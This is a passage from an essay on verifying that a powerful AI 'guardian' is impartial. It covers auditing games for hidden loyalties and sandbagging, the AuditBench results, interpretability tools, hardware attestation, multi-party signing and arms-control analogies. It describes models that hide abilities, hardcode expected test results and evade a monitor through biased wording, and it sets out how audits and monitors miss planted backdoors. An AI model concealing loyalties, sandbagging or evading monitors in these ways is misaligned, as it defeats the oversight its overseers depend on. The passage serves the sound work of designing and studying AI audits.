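All four teams examined the same model, so the success of three is less encouraging than it sounds. Sparse autoencoders could help uncover the objective, but Anthropic explains that the interpretability tools that worked did so by helping an auditor trace the odd behaviour to the training data responsible. When Anthropic later repeated the game with an auditor that had no access to those data, the auditor won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Descriptions of the activations raised this to 12–15%. If operators withhold part of the training data, searching the model's internals may therefore be much less effective for inspectors.

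The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models. Two of them hid some of their abilities during tests, which is called sandbagging. The other three were honest but could have distracting habits, such as switching languages. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had accused all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance. Probes for deception worked better than studying transcripts, but the harmless habits also triggered them.

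Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the game shows how easily auditors can mistake strangeness in an honest model for guilt. A guardian far more capable than its inspectors would probably do many things they found strange.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench*, released in February 2026, replaces the human teams with an AI investigator so that researchers can repeat the audit as often as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One of these is a secret loyalty, where the model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of two ways of instilling the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it.

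The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 investigations per tool. At the end of each investigation, it submitted ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
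| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with openings written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model's guesses at what a user would write, with prompts from the helper | 53.2% |
| Answers whose first words the helper had chosen | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

With the earlier prior of 0.3 and false-alarm rate of 5%, a detection rate of 58% reduces the outsider's doubt to about 0.16. That false-alarm rate is an assumption, because every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour and the experiment can't show how often the investigator would wrongly accuse a model without one. The ten guesses also inflate the 58% compared with a real inspection. An inspector who named ten suspicions about an impartial guardian would have made ten false accusations, so a treaty would have to require a single verdict.

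The three best tools need only black-box access. Five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations and received the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

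White-box tools sometimes helped the investigator. Using ordinary chat, it discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs when a sparse autoencoder showed patterns related to AI governance, which led it to ask about policy. With a helper that chose the first words of the model's answers, it succeeded in 15. In other cases, the tool produced relevant evidence but the investigator failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed patterns related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

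A better investigator would presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind, and Haiku 4.5 is no longer a strong model. But across all the tools, success averaged 51.3% on the easiest type of model and only 22.2% on the hardest. That gap is a bad sign for guardian inspections, because operators who wanted to hide a loyalty would choose the hardest type they could find.

### Better tools, and what they still miss

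*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a later 2026 paper, tests a better version of honesty steering, the tool that did worst in *AuditBench*. With this version, the investigator found 83–91% of the hidden behaviours in the document-trained models, compared with 42–44% without steering. However, the document-trained models were the easier ones.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) planted known behaviours in several hundred models and trained a small set of extra weights, the adapter, until each model described its own behaviour when asked. They then attached the same adapter to unfamiliar models. On *AuditBench* it reached 59%, six points above the next-best tool in their comparison but only one point above the 58.0% in the table. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (*WaXup*, November 2026) improved a similar adapter by 4.7 points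 on the benchmark's smaller models by also training it on blends of models with different behaviours.

An adapter of this kind could suit a guardian, because the operators could supply copies and rival states could plant test behaviours in them. But it often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter reported concealed abilities in 33.0% of answers from two models that were concealing them, and in 15.8% of answers from models that were not. It also works less well on behaviours that were present before the adapter was trained. When the researchers planted a behaviour after training the adapter, the model described it 22–26% of the time, but this fell to 8–10% when the model used to train the adapter already had the behaviour. Operators could therefore put a loyalty into the guardian early, so that every copy they gave to the inspectors already had it.

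To judge impartiality, outsiders need to know what the guardian would do if the parties traded places. Other experiments raise doubts about whether the tools help with this. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use sparse autoencoders, descriptions of activations, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved the predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they included a statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered.

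This hardly matters in an ordinary case, since inspectors can swap the parties and run the guardian again. But they need the tools for crises they can't stage, and for those the result is discouraging. The result doesn't count against the steering in the example above, because Karvonen and colleagues let the agents read activations but not change them.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found another weakness, using the part of the system that rebuilds activations as a stand-in for a human reader. The stand-in ranked the correct description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent description with a single false claim, it ranked the correct one higher only 60.2% of the time, in 35 comparisons (chance would give 50%). Training rewards a description for being close to the activations, not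 for ruling out a similar but false one. The two descriptions that inspectors most need to tell apart might differ only in which country the guardian is protecting.

Longer training may not solve this. When Bazzani and Mossing trained such systems on a small model, all their measures of usefulness improved at first, but some later declined even as the rebuilt activations kept getting closer to the originals. Extra training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones reduced the inventions, but they had to keep it short because the descriptions otherwise became vague.

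### Whether anyone can validate a detector

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. To measure how well a detector works, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith et al. argue that such examples don't yet exist for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Much apparent deception by language models may be closer to the camouflage of a stick insect, which misleads birds without intending to.

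One of their examples resembles a guardian's situation. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been concealing its reasons or have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. The behaviour alone doesn't show which, and nobody can say whether a deception detector should respond to it.

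Planting a behaviour on purpose doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may be playing a part. When Smith and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the role of a guard with something to hide from the president, it answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. The *AuditBench* models were trained to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, so their loyalty to Russia may also be closer to a role than a goal.

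The objection is strong against a detector of deceit but weaker against one of favouritism. B loses the same territory whether the guardian lets A's army through out of habit or as part of a deliberate plot, so inspectors can label a test model "favours A" without deciding what it intends. They still need examples of both habitual and planned favouritism, because a detector that recognises one may miss the other. Lamerton and Roger's models have narrow loyalties, but outsiders have most reason to fear broad ones. Kwon and colleagues treat it as an open question whether current methods can build a model with a broad loyalty for testing.

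*AGI and Lock-in* is more hopeful, suggesting that AI labour could make an exhaustive analysis of a system feasible. If AI workers could trace every route from the guardian's inputs to its decisions, inspectors would depend much less on labelled examples, much as an engineer who understands a circuit doesn't need a collection of broken ones. At one minute per weight, a million AI workers could examine a trillion weights in about two years, a task that would take a single worker almost 2 million years. The real task is harder because a weight means little on its own, and the possible combinations vastly outnumber the weights.

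AI can already help with the labelling. Karvonen and colleagues' AI investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments to find out what in a prompt caused an unexpected behaviour, for about $1–2 per investigation. At that price, inspectors could investigate a million unusual decisions for about $1–2 million. But they would need AIs that are capable enough to understand the guardian and don't share its loyalty.

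Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that a builder can give some kinds of model a hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection would find. This makes the training record more important, since it may show how a behaviour got in even when the finished weights do not.

### Calibrating on planted loyalties

Outsiders learn almost nothing from a report that inspectors found no loyalty to a favoured party unless they know how often those inspectors detect such loyalties when they exist. Inspectors can measure this on copies of the guardian. One group plants a loyalty in some of the copies, and a separate group examines all of them without knowing which ones have it. The share of copies with a planted loyalty that the second group catches estimates the detection rate, and the share of clean copies that it wrongly flags estimates the false-alarm rate.

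If inspectors catch all 30 loyalties planted in copies of the guardian, outsiders can be 95% confident that the detection rate for loyalties of that kind is at least 90%. To show a rate of 99.8%, which the earlier example required when the possible loss was 999 times the gain, inspectors would have to catch about 1,500 without missing one. Boëlle and colleagues have worked at this scale with small models, using a collection of 4,760, each with a planted interest in some topic. Doing so with a guardian would be expensive, and somewhat dangerous because each copy would be a disloyal guardian that somebody might steal.

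The copies also have to be realistic. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes that a test model should show the planted behaviour reliably, keep the original's abilities, and otherwise write and process text much as the original does. Many published test models fall short. In one collection of 19, a simple way of reading activations worked better on models that had kept more of their abilities, so tests on damaged models could make that tool look worse than it is. Tests can also make a tool look better than it is. Karvonen and colleagues point out that planted quirks often show up as concepts unrelated to the prompt, which makes them easy to find, whereas natural behaviours leave no such anomaly.

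That difference matters less for secret loyalties than for accidental misalignment, because real secret loyalties are also planted. But operators who adapt to the known tools may plant them more skilfully than inspectors do, so the inspectors' test cases should vary in sophistication. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives a rough scale, from a general ideological slant, through behaviour triggered by a phrase, to a model that schemes for its principal without any trigger. Inspectors should report a detection rate for each level, and should plant some of the test loyalties early in training.

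Suppose the inspectors catch 57 of 60 planted loyalties, wrongly accuse 2 of 60 clean copies, and find nothing in the guardian itself. An outsider who initially saw a 30% chance that the guardian had a hidden loyalty can lower that probability to about 2%. If the operators know a way of hiding a loyalty that these inspectors would catch only a fifth of the time, the same clean report lowers the probability only to about 26%.

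## Confirming that the inspected model is the one in use, and stays so

A clean inspection report covers only the weights that the operators gave the inspectors. It can't show which weights are running in the data centre that directs the drones. If the operators run a different set, outsiders have learned nothing from the replaying, paired testing and probing about the system that will judge their next dispute. Suppose the inspection has reduced an outsider's doubt about the inspected weights to 2%, but the outsider sees a 10% chance that the operators will run a partial substitute. The outsider's doubt about the system in use is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.9, or about 12%, mostly because of the possible switch.

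Operators may be able to change a guardian's behavior without changing its weights. A language model reads a block of standing instructions before each task, and new instructions can make the same weights behave differently. When Grok was looking up Elon Musk's opinions, xAI's first fix was to change those instructions. Operators could also alter the program that runs the weights. For example, a few lines of code could permanently steer the guardian by adding a pattern to its activations, a technique inspectors use to test it. A guardian that keeps notes from one case to the next could also become biased by them. Outsiders therefore have to establish exactly which weights, instructions, software, settings and memory the guardian is using.

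### Hashes and attestation

The operators can start by publishing a hash of all these files, which the parties keep with the inspection report. The inspectors must also have read the instructions, since a hash doesn't show whether an instruction is biased. Because a hash only identifies a file, the operators could still publish the right one and run something else.

Attestation is meant to close this gap. In outline, it works like this:

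1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into each chip and publishes what others need to check its signatures.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, then the weights and instructions as they load.
3. A verifier sends the machine a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the hashes together with that number, so that the operators can't send an old statement again.
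5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the inspected system.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using protected areas of a chip, which run only approved code, to show that the model under evaluation is also the model in use. They warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. A guardian's operators would have the chips in their own building and could spend years trying to break into them. If the operators extracted a single signing key, they could sign whatever statement the verifier expected.

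The manufacturer certifies the keys, so it could certify an extra one and keep it outside any chip, without having to extract anything. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, is subject to American law. If an American agency secretly ordered it to certify such a key, signatures made with that key would look valid to inspectors in Beijing. Chinese chips would give Washington the same worry. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for this approach, and the approach may not work between rivals until they have chips that both can trust.

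Even an accurate attestation covers only the machine that made it. Operators could keep one rack of inspected machines to answer the verifier while another rack made the decisions. The equipment that carries out the guardian's orders should therefore check that each order comes from an attested machine before obeying it. This would not help against a guardian that favours its principal by doing nothing, because there would be no order to check. To address this, the guardian could send the parties a signed list every few minutes of the situations it has considered, so that a gap in the list would be a reason for alarm.

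### Logs and recomputation

Operators might run the inspected system on inspection days and another one in between. A public log of every version makes this harder. Hashes can link its entries, as in Liu and Sharma's training records, so that nobody can remove one without being noticed. If the guardian's hardware can run only versions in the log, even a version that runs for 20 minutes leaves a permanent record.

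The operators could still show one log to their allies and another to their rivals, so the parties have to compare copies. Listing a version in the log also doesn't prove that anyone has examined it. If the operators start a version an hour after listing it, it may decide the outcome of a war before the inspectors have looked at it. New weights should therefore go through a waiting period before they are used, just as amendments to the mandate do before they take effect.

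Recomputation checks what the guardian produced, and relies less on the operators' chips. For every decision, the operators record the input, the random numbers used in choosing words, and the output. They immediately give the parties a hash of this record. A verifier later picks some decisions and reruns them with the inspected weights. As with training runs, random reruns rarely catch an isolated change. If a substitute model made ten of a month's million decisions and the verifier reruns 1,000, the chance of catching it is about 1%.

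Outsiders have an advantage here that they lack with training runs, because the injured party usually knows which decision to question. A government that was invaded after its call for help went unanswered can demand a rerun of that decision. The result would come too late to stop the invasion, but it could prevent the operators from blaming the lack of response on an honest error of judgement.

The verifier should compare the probabilities that the inspected model and the one in use give to each possible word, because even slight retraining would usually shift them. Comparing only verdicts isn't enough, since a well-made substitute would agree with the inspected model in almost every case. However, rounding differences between chips also shift the probabilities. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to make a model's outputs exactly repeatable, but they list detecting code and data designed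 to fool a verifier who reruns only part of the computation as an open problem. The verifier also needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the weights, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Recomputation also starts from the recorded input, so it can't show whether the operators doctored the satellite images before the guardian received them. Sensors could sign each image when they capture it, and the parties could keep their own recordings to compare with the recorded input.

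### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, already combines several of these measures. It handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Willison (2024), in *11th June 2024*, quotes the company's promise to publish the software images of every version in use and list them in a tamper-proof log. A user's device sends data only to a server that can attest to running listed software, so the device itself does the check, as a guardian's drones should.

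Two design requirements in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* would suit a guardian. The first is that the servers must give Apple's own engineers no privileged access, even during a severe outage. The second is that an attacker must not be able to target particular users. For a guardian, the second would mean that operators can't send one country's cases to a specially prepared machine.

Outside researchers can examine the published software for flaws and check that it appears in the log, but they can't confirm for themselves that every signing key is inside a genuine chip. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's assessment, says that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple also makes the phone that does the checking. The design should therefore protect well against a thief or a dishonest employee, but much less well against Apple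 itself. A rival state would worry mainly about the guardian's owner. Private Cloud Compute is designed to protect privacy, so even a perfect attestation would not show whether the model is fair.

### The Huawei centre

Britain spent a decade trying to check that inspected software matched the software in use. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury to inspect equipment for the country's networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed the same clearance as British intelligence staff. Government experts from what is now the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversaw the technical work.

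The inspectors received the source code that programmers write, but network equipment runs machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from it. Those instructions depend on the compiler's version and settings. To show that the code they had read was the code in use, the inspectors had to compile the program themselves and compare it with the installed copy, a test known as binary equivalence.

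*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes how slowly this went. The first attempt, in 2011, failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017. The inspectors had matched one product by the time of the previous annual review, and eight builds by the end of 2019. Each match was still a special project, because Huawei's ordinary build process didn't produce software that others could rebuild exactly. Also in 2019, Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of one 5G base station, and the inspectors had to analyse each separately.

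The board concluded that it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks from Huawei's equipment. A year later, its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* noted progress on binary equivalence but no overall improvement in software quality. By then American sanctions had undermined the inspection by changing which components Huawei could use. The NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it feared that it could no longer give enough assurance about them.

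The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. A guardian's operators could imitate Huawei's poor engineering to hide a substitution. They could send incomplete code, keep several versions in use and promise to do better next year, and inspectors would struggle to tell this from incompetence. The parties should insist on exactly repeatable builds and a single version before the guardian starts work, while they can still refuse to accept it.

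A guardian's weights are easier to check than a base station's software. They aren't compiled, so inspectors can hash the same file that the chips load. For the ordinary software around the weights, inspectors still face the difficulty that Huawei's inspectors had in matching compiled code to the source they had inspected.

### Influence after the inspection

Even if the running system matches the inspected one, the match lasts only until the next change. A guardian will need changing before long, because its software will have faults to repair and the watchman Neyman describes has to keep improving itself so that no competitor overtakes it. If a full inspection takes six months and a new version comes into use every three, inspectors will never finish with a version before it is replaced. The parties would have to either slow the upgrades, accepting some risk that a competitor catches up,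 or find a way to inspect only what has changed.

Operators can also influence what the guardian does without installing a new version. They could let the sensors over one region fall into disrepair, delay spare parts, or cut the electricity. Anyone who can switch the guardian off for a weekend can permit a war that weekend. Inspecting the weights would not reveal any of this, because the guardian would still be impartial whenever it was running.

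Governments already worry about this kind of influence in ordinary software. In September 2017 the United States ordered federal agencies to remove products made by Kaspersky, an antivirus company based in Moscow. Antivirus software can read and change almost anything on a computer, and its maker updates it constantly. Kaspersky responded by opening centres, the first in Zurich, where governments and customers could review its source code. It also moved many customers' data storage and processing from Russia to Switzerland.

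Kaspersky had offered to let an independent party verify its products, but in June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned it from selling software to American customers, and ended updates for existing customers that September. The department argued that Kaspersky was subject to Russian law and could use its access to install malicious software or withhold updates. The company said the decision was based on geopolitics and theoretical concerns. It had a point, in that reviewing the code would have been a fair way to judge the products as they were. But a review could reveal little about the next update, or about what the Russian government might order the company to put in it.

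### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 3 March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A memorandum described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which Anthropic might disable or alter during a war.

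Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, under two laws, and got opposite results. On 27 August it won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, whose *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and can't see what users ask it. A new version goes into use only after the department and its cloud providers have tested it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update.

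The court saw no grounds for expecting sabotage. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left only its distrust of a company that had publicly criticised it. The court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded the procurement law. It also observed that the record contained no explanation of why the department's own tests would fail to detect a hidden bias. One reason is that auditors who could only query a model rarely found the loyalties planted in experiments, but this applies equally to models from the suppliers that the department preferred.

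The other court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the opinion at length, says the majority read the law to cover the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, may manipulate a product to deny its function. The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble. When Anthropic said that it had no back door or kill switch, they answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

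Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms. The majority said it did not dispute the California court's conclusions under the narrower law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably grant it, because that court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The designation remains in force.

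In both disputes, officials cared more about the next version than about the one they had, but they saw different sources of danger. Even if Kaspersky was honest, it might have had to obey Moscow, whereas the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's own judgement about how its model should be used. Outsiders assessing a guardian would have to consider both what its builders want and what their government could force them to do.

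Whether or not the D.C. Circuit read the statute correctly, it is right that a customer who can't stay with the old version depends on whoever trains the new one. The Chinese government could raise the same objection to a guardian trained in California, and with more reason, because the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, while a country living under a guardian could not remove it.

### Requiring several signatures

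Joint authorisation would prevent any single party from making changes alone. Each of n parties would hold its own signing key, and the guardian's hardware would accept a change only if at least m of them had signed the change's hash. The mandate's amendment rules specify who should have a say in a change, and the signatures are meant to make those rules hard to bypass.

Sometimes the parties need to share control of one secret, such as the key that decrypts the weights when the guardian restarts. They can draw a straight line on a graph, let its height at zero be the secret, and give each party a different point on the line. Any two parties can reconstruct the line and read off the secret. One party alone learns nothing, because lines through its point can have any height at zero. Requiring three parties takes a parabola instead of a line, and so on. (In practice, the arithmetic uses whole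 numbers that wrap around at a large prime.)

Under an m-of-n rule, m parties acting together can abuse the guardian, and n − m + 1 can block a repair. Raising m makes abuse harder and blocking easier. Suppose each of five parties has a 10% chance of signing an abusive change, because someone has bribed, pressured or deceived it, and a 20% chance of failing to sign a necessary repair in time. If they act independently, the odds are as follows.

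| Signatures required | Abusive change goes through | Necessary repair is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Real governments would not act independently. If three of the five are close allies, a 3-of-5 rule lets one alliance rewrite the guardian. The parties could also require a signature from each bloc, but then each bloc could veto repairs or demand concessions in exchange for approving them.

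Any such rule is hardest to apply when a repair is urgent. In 2019 the Huawei centre found critical weaknesses in broadband equipment, and British operators had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board called "extraordinary action". Huawei fixed the weaknesses on schedule, but its patch added a command that could turn off other protections. If the repair had needed several governments' signatures, the network would have stayed exposed until the last one signed, and any government that signed in haste would have approved the new command.

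The parties could therefore require different numbers of signatures for different actions. New weights or instructions might need four signatures and a full inspection. An emergency repair might need three, and expire after a week unless a fourth party signs. Going back to an earlier, inspected version might need only two because it introduces nothing new, though that version may have a fault that somebody has since learned to exploit.

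The hardest threshold to set is the number of signatures needed to switch the guardian off. If it is low, a state planning an invasion needs only one or two allies to switch it off, but if it is high, everyone may be stuck with a guardian that has gone wrong. A temporary shutdown that needs few signatures might be tolerable if all the parties' forces were visible to one another while it lasted, though a surprise attack could still succeed before anyone reacted.

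All of these rules assume that the hardware refuses unsigned changes, but the hardware is in the operators' building. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't yet exist. For a guardian, this might mean resident inspectors from several countries, with their own cameras and locks on the racks. Dividing the machines among several countries would also prevent any one government from cutting the power to all of them, but each host would then have physical access to a copy of the weights.

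The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how hard it would be to get a great power to agree to this. The department complained in a memorandum that two contract terms amounted to an "operational veto", although Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Under a 4-of-5 rule, any two foreign governments could actually block the guardian's updates. Washington would probably object even more strongly to that, but without a rule like this, Washington would be asking every other country to trust whatever version it trained next.

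## Inspection that does not reveal military or commercial secrets

Almost every check described so far requires the operators to show a rival's experts something valuable. Inspectors who replay the training need the data and the code. Inspectors who search the internals need the weights, and anyone who leaves with the weights has a copy of the guardian. The guardian's memory would also hold what it has learned about everyone else, such as where each navy keeps its submarines. Even honest operators would therefore have good reasons to keep inspectors out, so outsiders can't take a refusal as proof that the guardian serves its operators.

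### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections reveal military secrets. Fear of cheating alone can't explain why agreements are rare, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. In the paper's model, if openness had no military side effects, some level of inspection would support a deal however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack it. The inspecting state can't commit to not using that knowledge, so the other state limits what inspectors may see.

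An agreement with inspections therefore has to meet two requirements. The detection rate, d, must be high enough to deter the inspected side from cheating, which sets a minimum. It must also be low enough that the inspecting side would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned, which sets a maximum. A deal exists only if

d_min ≤ d_max.

This can fail in a simplified version of the model, where d is the probability that inspectors detect cheating. Suppose the operators would gain 60 from running a biased guardian undetected and lose 40 if caught. Cheating is worth 60(1 − d) − 40d, or 60 − 100d, so they comply only if d is at least 0.6. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 50 to a rival state, and that breaking it is worth 20 + 75d, because more thorough inspections reveal more that the rival can use. The rival keeps the agreement only if d is at most 0.4, so no value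 of d satisfies both conditions.

| Detection rate | Operators' gain from cheating | Rival's payoff from breaking the deal (keeping it is worth 50) | Who breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 35 | The operators |
| 0.4 | 20 | 50 | The operators |
| 0.5 | 10 | 57.5 | Both |
| 0.6 | 0 | 65 | The rival |
| 0.8 | −20 | 80 | The rival |

No level of inspection works, although both sides would prefer an honest agreement to none. The most promising change is to reduce the 75, which measures how much useful information leaks as detection improves. If better methods reduced it to 40, the rival would keep the agreement at detection rates up to 0.75, and any rate between 0.6 and 0.75 would work. A guardian may need a much higher rate. Arms inspectors only have to deter cheating, but a country that could permanently lose its independence might not accept a guardian unless the detection rate were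 0.998. With the other numbers unchanged, the 75 would then have to fall to about 30.

Iraq shows what can happen when no such level exists. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. According to Coe and Vaynman, it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections it did allow never reassured Washington, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war.

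States have found it easier to limit weapons that they can monitor without the other side's help. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Satellites can't inspect a guardian's weights, so outsiders would need the operators' cooperation. Coe and Vaynman also expect the trade-off between verification and secrecy to be worse when what inspectors must see is close to other secrets. The two are very close in a guardian, because the activations that might reveal favouritism also reveal how it interprets radar images.

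### Teaching violators what to avoid

Inspecting a guardian poses a difficulty that inspecting a missile base does not, because the inspectors come from the states the guardian is supposed to watch. To judge whether it treats similar cases alike, they need to know what it counts as evidence of a planned invasion. If they learn that it monitors blood supplies near a border, their army can stock its field hospitals a year early.

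Suppose the guardian relies on ten independent signs of a planned attack, each with a 30% chance of giving an attacker away. An attacker who knows none of them escapes notice with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. An attacker who knows how to suppress seven of them escapes with probability 0.7³, or about 34%.

If only the great powers send inspectors, only the great powers learn these signs. The guardian would then be worse at catching them than at catching everyone else, so the inspection would make an impartial system partial in effect. The operators could change the signs afterwards, but then the guardian in use would no longer be the one the inspectors examined. It would be safer to keep the signs from all the inspectors and give them some other way to judge whether the guardian applies the signs evenly.

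### Information barriers

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. A state that agrees to dismantle a warhead has to show that the container holds a real warhead. A warhead's radiation would prove it, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the design.

An information barrier puts a machine between the measurement and the inspector. The two sides first agree on what to look for, such as weapons-grade plutonium above a certain mass. The host brings the item in a closed container. Inside a shielded cabinet, detectors record the item's radiation and a simple computer compares the readings with the agreed thresholds. The computer then switches on a green or red light, which is all the inspector sees, and the readings disappear when the power goes off. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment of this kind from 1996 to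 2002.

The light shows only whether the object passes the test that the parties agreed on, so a host could put a plain lump of plutonium in the container and get a green light while keeping the warhead. Both sides must also trust the cabinet. The host fears that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector fears that the light turns green whatever is in the container. Who should build the cabinet is a separate problem.

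### The zero-knowledge warhead test

In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that never produces the secret measurement, so no cabinet is needed to hide it. The test compares the item with a template, a warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine.

1. The inspector obtains the template, perhaps by choosing a missile at random from those on duty. A state is unlikely to have put fakes on its working missiles.
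2. The host, in private, prepares two sets of neutron detectors. Each detector starts with a count already in it, equal to an agreed total minus the number of neutrons that should get through a genuine warhead at that position.
3. The inspector chooses which set goes behind the template and which goes behind the item.
4. A beam of neutrons passes through each object, and the detectors add the neutrons that get through to the counts they already hold.
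5. The inspector reads the totals. A genuine item brings every detector to the agreed total, so the picture is blank.

These invented numbers, for an agreed total of 10,000, show how a fake would stand out.

| Position | Preloaded count | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the core | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2,600 | 10,600 |
| Behind the casing | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
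| Beside the warhead | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Neutron counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the count. The host randomizes the preloaded counts in the same way, so every total varies by about 100 whatever the warhead's shape, and inspectors can't learn the shape from the noise. The 600 extra counts behind the fake's core are six times this variation.

A dishonest host might preload one set of detectors to match a fake. But half the time the inspector will put that set behind the template, where the mismatch will show. If they repeat the test ten times with fresh detectors, the host's chance of passing every time is 1 in 1,024. The test reveals nothing secret if the host is honest, but it may expose part of a design if the host cheats. In 2016 Glaser, Goldston and others demonstrated the method on arrangements of metal cubes, not warheads.

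The analogy with AI fails because the parties have no trusted template to compare the guardian with. The comparison itself would be easier than it is for warheads, whose designs must stay hidden, since anyone can compare two sets of weights by their hashes. But inspectors can trust that a warhead taken from a working missile is genuine, because the state that deployed it was relying on it to explode. There is no guardian that everyone already accepts as honest, and the first one would have to gain that acceptance through the inspections that the parties are trying to avoid.

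### Proofs about a model

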